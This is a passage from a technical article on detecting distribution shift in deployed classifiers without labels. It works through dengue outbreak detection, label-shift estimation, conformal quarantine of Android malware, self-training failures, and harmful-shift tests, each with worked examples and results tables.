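If the first four scores are 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.9, the successive totals are 1.90, 3.28, 2.10 and 4.37. The detector raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Each update uses the larger of 1 and the old total, so a long quiet period doesn't count as evidence against a later outbreak.

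The formula requires the new prevalence, which nobody knows in advance. A second version of the detector therefore averages the evidence over a range of possible prevalences, here 60% to 80%, using only data from recent patients.

### How long detection takes

Evans and G'Sell measured delay as the average number of patients between the change and the alarm. Lowering a detector's threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms, so they set each threshold to give the same average time to a false alarm when nothing changes. This guarantee is weaker than an anytime-valid test's, because a CUSUM detector will eventually raise a false alarm in an unchanged stream, and the threshold only controls how often. With an average of 500 patients between false alarms, a clinic that sees 50 feverish children a day would have one about every ten days.

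| Detector | What it observes | Delay, false alarm every 500 patients | Delay, false alarm every 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | True dengue status | 11.7 | 13.6 |
| CUSUM | Rapid antigen test | 19.5 | 24.7 |
| CUSUM, new prevalence unknown | Classifier score | 25.6 | 30.0 |
| CUSUM, new prevalence known | Classifier score | 26.3 | 31.7 |
| CUSUM | Yes-or-no prediction, cut at 0.33 | 30.5 | 37.5 |
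| General change-point test | Classifier score | 36.2 | 44.6 |
| CUSUM | Yes-or-no prediction, cut at 0.5 | 41.2 | 56.0 |

Even with every patient's true status, the detector needed about 12 patients to detect the outbreak. Without labels it needed about 14 more, and much of that difference comes from misclassification. The rapid test and the classifier with a cutoff of 0.33 both catch 70% of dengue cases, but the rapid test wrongly flags only about 1% of the other patients, compared with 18% for the classifier. The detector found the outbreak 11 patients sooner with the rapid test.

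The scores worked better than yes-or-no predictions because a cutoff discards the difference between a score of 0.35 and one of 0.95. An earlier version of the work, Evans and G'Sell (2021), *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*, shows theoretically that as the scores approach the true probabilities, the detection delay approaches that of a detector that knows the true likelihood ratio. With yes-or-no predictions, the delay stays longer however much training data the classifier has, unless the readings separate the two classes completely.

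Not knowing the new prevalence did not worsen detection in this experiment, but the assumed range of 60% to 80% was narrow and contained the true value. When the prevalence rose gradually over 100 patients instead of all at once, all the detectors that Evans and G'Sell compared took longer to detect the change.

These delays would probably be longer in a real outbreak. Evans and G'Sell simulated the outbreak by drawing more dengue patients from the same hospital records, so label shift held by construction. In a real outbreak, parents might bring their children in earlier, when their platelet counts are still normal. The classifier also uses age, so label shift would fail if the outbreak affected older children than usual.

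### When the classes change as well

Evans and G'Sell also tested their detector on artificial data, including runs that violated the assumption that only the class proportions change. Each item had two readings, and the class averages started at (0, 0) for non-cases and (1.5, 1.5) for cases. The share of cases rose from 40% to 70% in every run. When the class averages stayed the same, the detector took 29 items to raise an alarm. It took 70 items when the averages also moved towards each other, to (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1), and 184 when they met in the middle.

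In the most extreme run, the class averages crossed, moving to (1, 1) for non-cases and (0.5, 0.5) for cases. The detection delay was 541 items, longer than the average of 500 items before a false alarm. The average of each reading across both classes had risen only from 0.60 to 0.65, because the new cases looked less like cases and their larger number offset this. A general change-point test on the same scores, which makes no assumption about the kind of change, detected the change after 177 items.

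Prevalence rose in all of these runs, so they measure how often the detector misses an outbreak, not how often a change in the non-cases causes a false alarm.

### Recovering the new prevalence

An alarm does not give the size of the change. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, showed how to estimate the new prevalence of every class from predicted classes alone. Their test for a change, black-box shift detection, uses only the classifier's outputs and works even if the classifier is inaccurate or biased. They later learned that epidemiologists had used the same estimator in 1966 to correct the results of screening tests.

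The method starts from the confusion matrix, a table that the operator computes on labelled held-out data. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the share of all items that belong to class *j* and the classifier assigns to class *i*. Dividing each column by its total gives the rate at which the classifier assigns items of class *j* to class *i*.

Under label shift these rates stay the same, so the new share of predictions for each class is a sum over the true classes:

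new share predicted as i = sum over j of (rate at which class j receives prediction i) × (new prevalence of j)

With ten classes, this gives ten equations in ten unknown prevalences. If the matrix is invertible, they have exactly one solution. If the predicted shares have not changed, the old prevalences still solve the equations, so the prevalences have not changed either. Under label shift, a two-sample test on the predicted classes therefore detects any change in prevalence, given enough data.

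The matrix is not invertible if the classifier cannot distinguish some classes. For example, if it treats two kinds of fever identically, one could replace the other without affecting the predictions. The held-out data must also contain every class that occurs in the stream, since the equations have no term for a new one.

For two classes, the matrix is invertible if TPR and FPR differ, and the solution is

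prevalence = (flagged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the earlier example, the TPR was 90%, the FPR was 5%, and the flagged rate rose from 13.5% to 17.75%. The formula estimates the new prevalence as 12.75/85, or 15%. This is correct if only the class proportions changed. If instead the FPR rose to 9.7%, the true prevalence is still 10%, so the estimate is 50% too high. In the covariate shift case, the true prevalence was 12.8%, but the formula still gives 15%.

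Such errors matter more when the denominator, TPR − FPR, is small. With this classifier, each extra point of FPR adds about 1.1 points to the estimated prevalence. Sampling error grows in the same way. The updated Epic sepsis model's TPR (60%) and FPR (17%) at Michigan are closer together than this classifier's. An estimate from 1,000 independent encounters there would have a standard error of about 2.9 points, so the hospital could hardly tell a prevalence of 4% from one of 8%.

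Lipton and colleagues tested the detection method on images of handwritten digits by removing some of the fives from the reference data. When they removed none, the p-values were uniformly distributed, as they should be. The test was more powerful than a standard test on the images themselves, and its power increased as the classifier improved.

### Early and later comparisons

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared black-box shift detection with other label-free tests on a wider range of changes. It used two ten-class datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs, and took between 10 and 10,000 items from the changed stream. Some changes removed part of one class, which is label shift. Others added noise to the images, rotated, moved or enlarged them, or altered them to fool a classifier. Most changes affected 10%, 50% or all of the images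 concerned. The table gives the percentage of runs in which a test at the 5% level detected the change.

| Test and change | 100 items | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities, all changes | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Predicted classes only, all changes | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Raw pixels, all changes | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Class probabilities, part of one class removed | 7% | 40% | 70% |
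| Class probabilities, medium noise | 13% | 23% | 37% |
| Class probabilities, strong rotation, movement and zoom | 70% | 97% | 100% |

The test on the classifier's class probabilities had the best overall results, although Lipton and colleagues designed the approach for label shift and most of the changes were of other kinds. It was much worse at detecting label shift than strong distortions, partly because some of the label shifts were tiny. Removing a tenth of the items in one of ten equal classes lowers that class's share from 10% to 9.1%, which is hard to detect in a sample of 1,000 items.

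Reacting to so many kinds of change helps detect that something has changed, but not identify what. The estimate from the confusion matrix would be wrong for a rotated image.

Tests on a classifier's outputs also miss many changes in medical images. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) later showed this with chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*. The output tests detected changes in prevalence best, but they detected less than 5% of the changes in the ratio of male to female patients on chest X-rays. With 250 mammogram exams, they detected 25% of the changes in the mix of scanners, while tests on image features from most of the neural networks tried detected at least 80%. But the feature tests detected fewer than half of the changes in prevalence.

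Roschewitz and colleagues used this difference to identify the type of change. After an alarm, their method estimates the new prevalence as if label shift held, and resamples the reference images to match it. If the features of the resampled reference no longer differ significantly from those of the new images, the method attributes the alarm to prevalence. If they still differ, something else has changed, and the method compares the outputs before and after resampling to decide whether the prevalence changed too. (The paper formally defines label shift as preserving P(Y|X), but this procedure requires P(X|Y) to stay the same.)

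With 1,000 new images, the method correctly identified 95% of changes in prevalence and 85% of mixed changes. With 500 images, it correctly identified 85% of changes in prevalence and 89% of changes in scanner or site. These figures depend on how the researchers made the changes. They resampled images by diagnosis, sex, scanner or source, so every change in prevalence was an exact label shift. The method also treats the lack of a significant difference as evidence for label shift. With few images, the test can be too weak to detect a subtle change in the scanner, and the method then attributes that change to prevalence.

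### Testing whether label shift fits

Resampling the reference is one way to test whether the new inputs are a mixture of the old class-conditional distributions. Lipton and colleagues propose estimating the new prevalences, re-weighting the old labelled items to match, and comparing them with the new items. If the two sets differ by more than sampling error can explain, label shift alone did not produce the new data.

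This test needs more than the predicted classes, because with two classes, any flagged rate between the FPR and the TPR matches some prevalence exactly. The flagged rate of 17.75% therefore could not have ruled out label shift. Only a rate outside that range could. A flagged rate of 3%, for example, would imply an impossible prevalence of −2.4%, though for a rare class a slightly negative estimate may be only noise.

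Scores or inputs provide more information, but the test may need many items. In the earlier two-class example, class 1 moved from N(2,1) to N(1.5,1) while each class still made up half of the stream. The closest mixture of the old classes has 37% of items in class 1, and its Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance from the new data is 0.038. The test would need roughly 1,250 items to detect a gap this small. Comparing the predicted-class-1 group with its held-out reference raises an alarm after about 240 items, so for the next thousand items the operator would know that something had changed but could not exclude label shift.

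The test also cannot detect some changes, however many items it uses. Suppose the prevalence stays at 10%, but one non-case in 18 now has another illness that produces exactly the same readings as a true case. These patients make up 5% of the stream. The inputs are then 15% case readings and 85% old non-case readings, the same distribution as after a true rise in prevalence to 15%, so the fit would be perfect. But the FPR has risen to 9.7%, and only about half of the flagged patients are cases, compared with 76% under label shift.

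A good fit therefore does not confirm label shift. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes this limit for shift assumptions in general. In *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, Tasche (2026) notes that pure label shift has been criticized as too narrow for common tasks, and studies a broader assumption that covers both label shift and covariate shift.

Estimating prevalence also requires the class-conditional distributions to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others (Lecestre, 2025, *Robust Label Shift Quantification*). If a third illness had the same distribution of readings as an even mixture of two others, many sets of prevalences would fit the inputs equally well, even though label shift held.

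Support for the assumption has to come from outside the unlabelled stream. One source is medical knowledge, since doctors expect the virus to cause the same symptoms whether it is common or rare. Evans and G'Sell also chose their eight readings partly because these fitted the assumption in exploratory analysis. If labels arrive, an operator can test a proposed correction. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* describes an anytime-valid test that compares how well the corrected and uncorrected models predict the labelled outcomes. A rejection favours the correction over the old model, but it doesn't prove that the class-conditional distributions stayed the same.

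Labelled data from other hospitals give some indication of how stable symptoms are. Evans and G'Sell cite *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets*, which found in five public data sets that predictions do not always generalize to new populations. They recommend training the classifier on patients from the population where it will be used.

*Prognostic prediction of dengue hemorrhagic fever in pediatric patients* describes models, trained at two Thai hospitals, that predict which children with suspected dengue will develop a severe form of the disease. At each hospital, the models trained on local patients had a higher AUROC than those trained at the other hospital. AUROC measures how often a model ranks a random case above a random non-case, so it does not depend on prevalence. If the hospitals differed only in prevalence, each model would have the same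 AUROC at both, so the local models could not be better at each one. Unless the differences in AUROC were sampling noise, patients in the same class, or their measurements, therefore differed between the hospitals, even though both followed standardised protocols. Dengue patients' readings may be more stable from one season to the next at a single hospital than they are between hospitals.

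## Android malware: testing each item against its assigned class

The dengue detector assumed that patients' symptoms stay the same when the disease becomes more common. A similar assumption fails for malware, because its writers deliberately change the class-conditional distribution by rewriting it to get past detectors and trying to make it look like harmless software. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) explain in *Transcending TRANSCEND* that security researchers usually call every kind of change in the stream "concept drift", since it is very hard to work out how much error each kind causes.

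In *Transcend*, Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017) proposed testing items one at a time instead of testing a whole predicted-class group. Their system measures how typical each app is of its assigned class and quarantines atypical apps for further analysis. They call its statistical part a conformal evaluator, after conformal prediction, a method that makes predictions with a guaranteed error rate. Barbero and colleagues later built a faster version, Transcendent, and tested it on more realistic data.

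### From a score to a p-value

A nonconformity score measures how unlike a class an item is. For a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, Barbero and colleagues use the distance from the boundary with a minus sign in front. Items close to the boundary then have the highest scores. The evaluator compares the new item's score with those of calibration items, which are past items of known class that the developers held out from training:

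p-value = (calibration items of the predicted class that score at least as high) / (all calibration items of that class)

Suppose the classifier labels two new apps benign, and ten benign calibration apps lie on the benign side of the boundary at distances 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.8, 2.1, 2.4 and 2.9. Each app's score is the negative of its distance. The first new app, at distance 0.4, scores −0.4. Only one of the ten calibration apps, the one at 0.2, scores at least as high, so the p-value is 0.1. The second new app is at distance 1.2. Four calibration apps score at least as high, so its p-value is 0.4. With a threshold of 0.25, the system would quarantine the first app and accept the label of the second.

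Each class has its own threshold. If new items of a class come from the same distribution as its calibration items, all p-values are about equally likely, so a threshold of 0.1 quarantines roughly one in ten of them even when nothing has changed. (A conformal test martingale accumulates such p-values into an anytime-valid test of the whole stream, whereas Transcend judges each item alone.)

The original procedure retrained the classifier once for every calibration item, which Barbero and colleagues estimate would have taken 1.9 years of processor time on their data. Transcendent includes versions that need less computation. One holds out one part of the training data for calibration and needs 11.5 processor hours. Another splits the data into ten parts, trains ten classifiers that each leave out a different part, and accepts a label only if more than half of the ten accept it.

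### Five years of Android apps

The 2017 experiment used Drebin, a published Android malware detector built on a linear SVM, trained on one collection of apps and tested on another, called Marvin. Jordaney's *Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats* (2019) reports that the evaluator filtered out 2,386 malicious apps and 241 benign ones from the first batch of Marvin apps. A second batch contained 4,500 apps of each class. If the first was the same size, the evaluator filtered out about 53% of its malware and 5% of its benign apps.

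The two collections may have differed for reasons other than the evolution of malware. Barbero and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far apart the feature distributions of the training and test malware were. It was 697 for the 2017 experiment and averaged 190 for their own data, so they concluded that merging the collections had made changed apps easier to spot.

Their own test used 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious apps dated from January 2014 to December 2018, all from one archive. They trained and calibrated Drebin on the 2014 apps and tested it month by month on the next four years without retraining. They chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 score on the kept apps while quarantining less than 15% of the calibration apps. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged apps that are malware) and the true-positive rate. The table gives the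 average F1 over the 48 test months.

| Apps scored | Calibration close to the original method | One held-out part | Ten-part vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All apps, no quarantine | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Kept, thresholds on p-values | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Quarantined, thresholds on p-values | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Kept, thresholds on the SVM's probabilities | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Quarantined, thresholds on the SVM's probabilities | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

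Without quarantine, the classifier became worse than random in under a year. With the first two kinds of calibration, F1 on the kept apps stayed above 0.8 for two years. The quarantine rate began near its calibrated level and rose each year, to an average of 26 apps a day instead of the planned 20. The share of benign apps in quarantine stayed fairly stable, while the share of malware grew as the classifier got worse. Barbero and colleagues take this as support for their view that changes in malware caused most of the decline.

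They also conclude from the zeros in the table that the classifier would have misclassified every quarantined app. But F1 ignores benign apps that the classifier correctly labels as benign, so a zero means only that the classifier detected none of the malware in quarantine. At 26 apps a day, the quarantine took in about 38,600 apps over four years, and the whole data set has only 26,387 malicious apps, so at least 12,000 quarantined apps were benign. Their conclusion holds only if the classifier would have labeled all of these benign apps as malware.

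### What a low p-value means

An item can have a low p-value because it lies near the boundary, even if the stream has not changed. In the earlier two-class example, let class 0, N(0,1), be benign apps and class 1, N(2,1), be malware, in equal numbers, with the cut at 1. If the calibration items are the correctly classified ones, a p-value threshold of 0.1 quarantines everything within about 0.3 of the cut. That is 14.5% of an unchanged stream, and 57% of the quarantined apps have the correct label. The quarantine catches only 39% of the classifier's errors, because the rest lie farther from the cut.

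A changed class can also produce low p-values if its items move towards the boundary, and so can a new kind of item. Jordaney trained a classifier to sort Windows malware into families, leaving out the Tracur family, and then gave it Tracur samples. The samples' p-values were all close to zero, although the classifier's probability for some of them was above 0.5. A p-value near zero can therefore occur with an ordinary error, a correct label, a shifted class or a new one, and someone has to examine the item to find out which.

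Whether a new kind of item gets a low p-value depends on the nonconformity score. If the score is based on distance from an SVM's boundary, an app unlike anything in the training data gets a p-value near 1 when it falls far from the boundary. Distance from the centre of the class, which Barbero and colleagues list as another possible score, would give the same app a low p-value.

Neither score detects a misclassified item that closely resembles the wrong class. Suppose a malicious torch app has such ordinary features that it lies 2.5 on the benign side of the boundary. Nine of the ten benign calibration apps in the example above score at least as high, so its p-value is 0.9. The p-value measures how well the app fits its assigned class, so the system accepts the label. If its features are identical to those of a harmless app, no score computed from them can tell the two apart.

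Such errors are common in real data. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, ran ten malware classifiers and four versions of Transcendent on Android apps from 2022 to 2024, retraining them each month on 400 newly labelled apps. They measured what share of each month's errors were among the 400 apps each score ranked as most doubtful. Choosing 400 apps at random would have caught 12% of the errors on average. The scores caught 17% to 31%, and the conformal p-values 25% to 27%.

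One of the other scores, from a system called CADE, measures an app's distance from the centres of the known classes. Among the 1% of apps it ranked as most typical, 16.8% had the wrong label, about twice the usual error rate of 8.1%.

The p-values' large advantage over probabilities in the 2020 experiment, shown in the table above, probably came from judging each class on its own scale and from where the thresholds fell. Within one predicted class, a single SVM's probability normally rises with distance from the boundary, so it ranks the apps in the same order as the p-value does. Herzog and colleagues also measured how far each score's ranking of errors fell short of a perfect one. The shortfall was 5.17 for a five-part version of Transcendent's vote on Drebin and 5.18 for Drebin's plain distance, so the p-values added almost no information about which apps were misclassified.

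### The quarantine rate over time

A single p-value cannot distinguish an ordinary error from a change, but the share of quarantined items can help. In a stationary stream, a fixed classifier with fixed thresholds quarantines the same share of items every month, apart from sampling noise. A steady rate of errors therefore keeps the share flat, while a growing change should raise it. Barbero and colleagues recommend retraining when the share rises, which they treat as a sign that the classifier is getting worse. In a test on Windows malware, their evaluator quarantined more files in a month when changed malware surged, and the kept files contained no additional errors.

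The line does not always rise, though. The table below shows the two-class example as malware moves step by step towards the benign apps. The thresholds stay fixed, and each class makes up half of the stream.

| Average of the malware class | Malware missed | All apps misclassified | Apps quarantined | Errors among kept apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (no change) | 15.9% | 15.9% | 14.5% | 11.3% |
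| 1.5 | 30.9% | 23.4% | 17.7% | 18.8% |
| 1.0 | 50.0% | 32.9% | 19.0% | 29.6% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 42.5% | 17.7% | 41.1% |
| 0.0 | 84.1% | 50.0% | 14.5% | 50.0% |

The quarantine rate rises while malware crosses the boundary and falls once most of it has crossed. When malware has become identical to benign apps, the rate is back at its starting value of 14.5%, but half of the accepted labels are wrong. An operator who sees the rate rise and then fall could easily conclude that the problem was over.

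Like the flagged rate, the quarantine rate depends on class proportions. Suppose the system quarantines 30% of malware and 10% of benign apps, and malware makes up 10% of the stream, so the overall rate is 12%. The rate rises to 16% if malware's share of the stream triples while both classes stay the same. It also rises to 16% if the malware changes so much that the system quarantines 70% of it, but only this change calls for a new classifier. Splitting the rate by predicted class is of limited help because missed malware is counted among the apps predicted benign.

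Changes are also harder to detect when malware is rare. If malware makes up 10% of the stream in the two-class example, moving its average from 2.0 to 1.5 nearly doubles the share of malware that the classifier misses, but raises the quarantine rate only from 14.5% to 15.2%.

The thresholds also affect how strongly the quarantine rate reacts to change. Barbero and colleagues repeated their Android test with thresholds that quarantined as few apps as possible while keeping F1 at 0.8 or more on the calibration data. The quarantine rate then stayed below 10% throughout the test, even as the malware changed and F1 on the kept apps fell.

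Herzog and colleagues reset the thresholds each month, using the previous six months of scores, so that analysts would receive about 400 apps. All four versions of Transcendent quarantined slightly fewer apps than planned, and the shortfall grew, while the underlying classifiers lost about 1.3 points of F1 a month. Part of the shortfall arose because the number of arriving apps fell during the test, so each threshold was based on busier months. Resetting thresholds from recent scores also adjusts for gradual change, which keeps the workload predictable for an operator but removes most of the signal that something has changed.

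The size of the decline also depends on the data. Five of the methods in the 2025 comparison also ran on three older collections of Android apps. On one, F1 fell by up to 0.55 points a month, and on the other two it stayed nearly flat or rose.

### When the classifier learns from its own predictions

Analysts can label only a small share of new apps, so some systems retrain on labels that the classifier itself assigns, known as pseudo-labels. One such system is DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector in which five linear models vote. It screens new apps by comparing them with a small buffer of recent apps, using a measure very similar to the conformal p-value. When Barbero and colleagues tested it on two years of changing data, it performed well until the last four months, then deteriorated as bad pseudo-labels made the models worse and the worse models produced worse pseudo-labels. Kan,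 Pendlebury and colleagues traced the same failure to flaws in how DroidEvolver creates and uses pseudo-labels, and designed a more robust version, DroidEvolver++ (*Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, 2021).

*ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) compared several self-training methods on five collections of Android, Windows and PDF files, and showed how severe these self-reinforcing errors can be. On one Windows collection, a random forest that was never updated flagged 3.5% of benign files as malware. An adaptive random forest trained on its own predicted labels flagged 92%, and DroidEvolver++ flagged 25%.

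The two-class example shows how this can happen after a change that would not raise a fixed classifier's error rate. Suppose malware falls to 20% of the stream, as in the earlier label shift, and the classifier retrains by placing its cut halfway between the averages of the two groups it has just predicted. The cut moves from 1 to about 0.86, although the best position is now 1.69. More benign apps then land in the malware group and lower its average, which lowers the cut again at the next update, until it settles near 0.61. At that point the classifier flags 40% of the apps and misclassifies 23.4%. If it had never updated, it would have flagged 29.5% and misclassified 15.9%.

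ADAPT, a method from Alam and colleagues, tries to prevent this by keeping the original labelled data in every retraining and by setting a different confidence threshold for each class. In the Android dataset APIGraph, a file needed a probability of about 0.96 to 0.98 to enter the training data as benign, but only 0.63 to 0.70 to enter it as malware. ADAPT also adjusts these thresholds each month. An earlier paper, *MORPH* (Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues, 2024), explains the difference. Malware authors try to make their software look harmless, so most new errors are missed malware, and a low-confidence malware label is more likely to be right than a low-confidence benign one.

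On APIGraph, with test apps from mid-2013 to 2018, ADAPT raised a neural network's F1 score from 57 to 77 out of 100. Retraining on the true labels gave 89. With a classifier based on decision trees, ADAPT cut the share of missed malware from 43% to 22% but raised false alarms from 1.0% to 2.3% of benign apps. Errors among its malware pseudo-labels grew over time, especially after four years. *LFreeDA* (2025), a later system for Windows malware, avoids repeated self-training for this reason.

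Self-training also undermines the monitoring. A self-training classifier's flagged rate can climb for months after the stream has stopped changing, as in the example, whereas a fixed classifier's rate can change only if the stream does. If the calibration items come from pseudo-labelled data, disguised malware also joins the benign reference, and similar malware then gets higher p-values. One safeguard that takes little compute is to run a frozen copy of the original classifier on the same stream. In the two-class example, the frozen copy would keep flagging 29.5% of the apps after the one real change, so the operator could attribute the self-training classifier's further rise to 40% to its updates.

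## Tracking predicted errors in place of true ones

Two streams can move equally far from the old data and affect a classifier's error rate in opposite ways. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) gives an example from US census data. A model that predicts income had an error rate of 17.1% in California, 14.9% in Washington, DC, and 27.8% in South Dakota, although the average inputs in DC and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts. An operator who wants alarms only for shifts that raise the error rate beyond a stated tolerance therefore has to monitor the errors themselves.

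### The test with true labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, do this for streams whose true classes arrive after the predictions. The operator computes an upper confidence bound on the old error rate once, from held-out labelled items. With each new label, the operator also updates a lower confidence bound on the running error rate, which is the classifier's average error since deployment. The alarm rule is

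lower bound on running error > upper bound on old error + tolerance

In the earlier example with two normal distributions, the classifier misclassifies 15.9% of items. If the operator finds this rate in 1,000 held-out items, a standard 95% upper bound is 19.8%, and a tolerance of 5 points puts the alarm threshold at 24.8%. If class 1 then falls from half of the stream to a fifth, the error rate stays at 15.9%. The two-sample tests on predicted classes reject after this change, but the running error does not justify an alarm. If instead the average of class 1 moves from 2 to 1, the error rate rises to 32.9%, and the lower bound on the running error eventually passes the threshold.

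The margin for sampling error can make the test miss a real increase in error. If class 1 moves only to 1.5, the error rate rises to 23.4%, which is more than 5 points above the old rate but still below the 24.8% threshold, so the test will almost never raise an alarm. With 10,000 held-out items, the threshold would be 22.1%, and the test would detect the change.

The operator can check the rule after every item because the lower bound is a confidence sequence, which means that, with a chosen probability, it stays below the true running error at all steps simultaneously. A false alarm can occur only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong, so if each fails with a probability of at most 5%, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%. With an ordinary lower bound recomputed after every item, this probability would exceed 10%, just as repeated ordinary tests exceed their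 stated error rate. The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, but it requires the items to be independent, and in real streams they often are not.

On images of handwritten digits, the test treated blurring and an added zigzag line as mostly benign. Only moving the digit within the frame, arguably the mildest of the three distortions to a person, consistently caused alarms.

Averaging over the whole stream makes the test slow to react to a late change. Suppose the error rate is 5% for the first 10,000 items and then jumps to 20%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the running error passes 10% only after another 5,000 items, and the alarm comes even later.

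The Python library MAPIE includes this test, but its guide, *Detect harmful shifts with RiskMonitoring*, notes that the test needs at least some labels. For streams without labels, the guide refers readers to *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* by Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024).

### Predicting the errors

Amoukou and colleagues keep the structure of the test and replace the missing errors with predictions. They train a second model, the error estimator, to predict the size of the classifier's error on an item from that item's input, using labelled items that the classifier did not train on. Its simplest use is the plug-in test, which puts the predicted errors into the alarm rule as if they were true ones.

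The plug-in test requires predicted errors close in size to the true ones, and error estimators are rarely that accurate. In most of these experiments, the predictions explained only 10% to 26% of the variance in the true errors. Amoukou and colleagues therefore use the estimator only to separate items with high errors from items with low ones, which it may do well even if it predicts the size of the errors poorly.

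This takes two thresholds. Items whose true error is above the first threshold are high-error items. If the error is 1 for a misclassification and 0 otherwise, these are the misclassified items. Items whose predicted error is above the second threshold are suspect. The operator tries a grid of threshold pairs on labelled calibration items and discards every pair for which the share of suspect items with low true error exceeds a limit, such as 20%. Of the remaining pairs, the operator keeps the one that marks the largest share of high-error items as suspect.

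In the stream, the operator can observe only the share of suspect items. Some high-error items are not suspect, and some suspect items have low errors, so

share of high-error items ≥ share of suspect items − share of items that are suspect but have low error

The last term requires labels, so the method uses its value from the calibration data instead. This is valid if, over the stream so far, the average share of suspect items with low error never exceeds the share in the calibration data. The false-alarm guarantee depends on this assumption. Subtracting margins for sampling error gives a lower bound on the share of high-error items.

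Amoukou and colleagues describe two alarm rules. The total-error rule compares this lower bound with the old share of all high-error items, plus the tolerance. It reacts slowly because the lower bound leaves out high-error items that are not suspect, while the old share includes them. The other rule compares the lower bound with the old share of items that were both suspect and high-error. Here the old true errors cancel out. Apart from sampling margins, the condition becomes

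share of suspect items now > old share of suspect items + tolerance

Amoukou and colleagues used this suspect-share rule in their main experiments. It amounts to a flagged-rate test on the error estimator and uses true errors only to train the estimator and choose the thresholds.

### What the experiments measured

One experiment used celebrity photographs and a neural network that performs badly on blond men. After 4,990 images, the researchers filled the stream almost entirely with photographs of blond men. The labelled test detected the change quickly, while the plug-in test took much longer. The bound based on suspect items stayed close to the one Amoukou and colleagues computed from the true errors.

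A larger experiment used four tabular datasets, on house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health. The researchers withheld most items of one kind from the classifier's training data (for example, most houses above the median on some feature) and later fed them gradually into the stream. They also used US census records to test natural shifts. For each state, they trained a classifier on 2014 data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then applied it to data from the other states from 2014 to 2018. The stream changed after 3,300 items.

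| Test | Withheld items: harmful shifts detected | Withheld items: alarms that were false | Census: harmful shifts detected | Census: alarms that were false | Census: average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect-share rule | 83% | 11% | 48% | 1.9% | 427 items |
| Plug-in test | 67% | 41% | 1% | 19% | 1,645 items |

Only 0.4% of the total-error rule's alarms on the census data were false, but it detected far fewer shifts, and none on the house prices.

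The scores for withheld items are hard to compare because each test had its own definition of harm. Amoukou and colleagues counted a shift as harmful if the same test, run on the true errors, raised an alarm. By this standard, 2,971 of the 7,273 shifts were harmful for the suspect-share rule, but only 1,218 for the plug-in test. When fewer shifts are harmful, a larger share of the alarms will be false, even if the test raises alarms on benign shifts at the same rate. If the average scores applied to all the shifts together, the plug-in test would have raised an alarm on about 9% of its benign shifts and the suspect-share rule on about 7%.

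The design also favoured error estimators. The classifier was known to do poorly on photographs of blond men, and the estimator had been trained on labelled examples of them. The stream then contained more of these photographs, which is the change an estimator trained on old errors should detect best.

### Same inputs with new labels, and new inputs

Suppose 10% of the old items are hard, and the classifier misclassifies 85% of these and 5% of the rest, which are ordinary. Its overall error rate is then 13%. The error estimator has learned these rates exactly and marks the hard items as suspect. With a tolerance of 5 points and no sampling noise, the labelled test raises an alarm when the error rate passes 18%, and the suspect-share rule raises one when the suspect share passes 15%.

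| What happened | True error | Average predicted error | Suspect items | Suspect-share rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% | 13% | 10% | No alarm, correctly |
| Hard items grow to 20% of the stream | 21% | 21% | 20% | Correct alarm |
| Inputs stay the same, but new labels raise the error on ordinary items to 25% | 31% | 13% | 10% | Missed |
| Hard items grow to 20%, but new labels cut the error on them to 15% | 7% | 21% | 20% | False alarm |
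| A new kind of item, which the estimator treats as ordinary, makes up 20%; the classifier misclassifies 60% of it | 22.4% | 11.4% | 8% | Missed |
| A new kind of item, which the estimator treats as hard, makes up 20%; the classifier misclassifies 5% of it | 11.4% | 27.4% | 28% | False alarm |

In the third row, the error rate more than doubles, but the estimator's output cannot change because its inputs have not. This is concept shift with unchanged inputs, and the general argument against label-free accuracy estimates shows that it cannot be detected without labels. Solozobov likewise lists drift of the proxy model as the blind spot of monitors that rely on an auxiliary model. The assumption behind the guarantee holds perfectly in this row, since 1.5% of items are still suspect but correctly classified, yet the guarantee limits only false alarms and not missed shifts.

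The last two rows depend on how the estimator treats inputs unlike any it has seen. A random forest, which Amoukou and colleagues used for the tabular data, places such an input in a region at the edge of the old data and gives it that region's prediction, so whether the prediction is right is largely luck.

Podkopaev and Ramdas constructed a stream in which predicted errors could miss a real rise in errors. Half of the items lie in a cluster at the centre of a plane and half on a ring around it, and an item's class depends only on its distance from the centre. The old data cover only the right-hand third of the ring, so a straight line separates the two classes well. Later, the ring items spread all the way around. P(Y|X) has not changed, but the line now misclassifies most items in the new part of the ring, which holds a third of the stream. Their test, which uses true labels, detected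 this after a small number of items. An estimator trained on the old data would probably predict low errors on the far left, since the nearest old items are in the central cluster, where the line was right.

### How often the assumption holds

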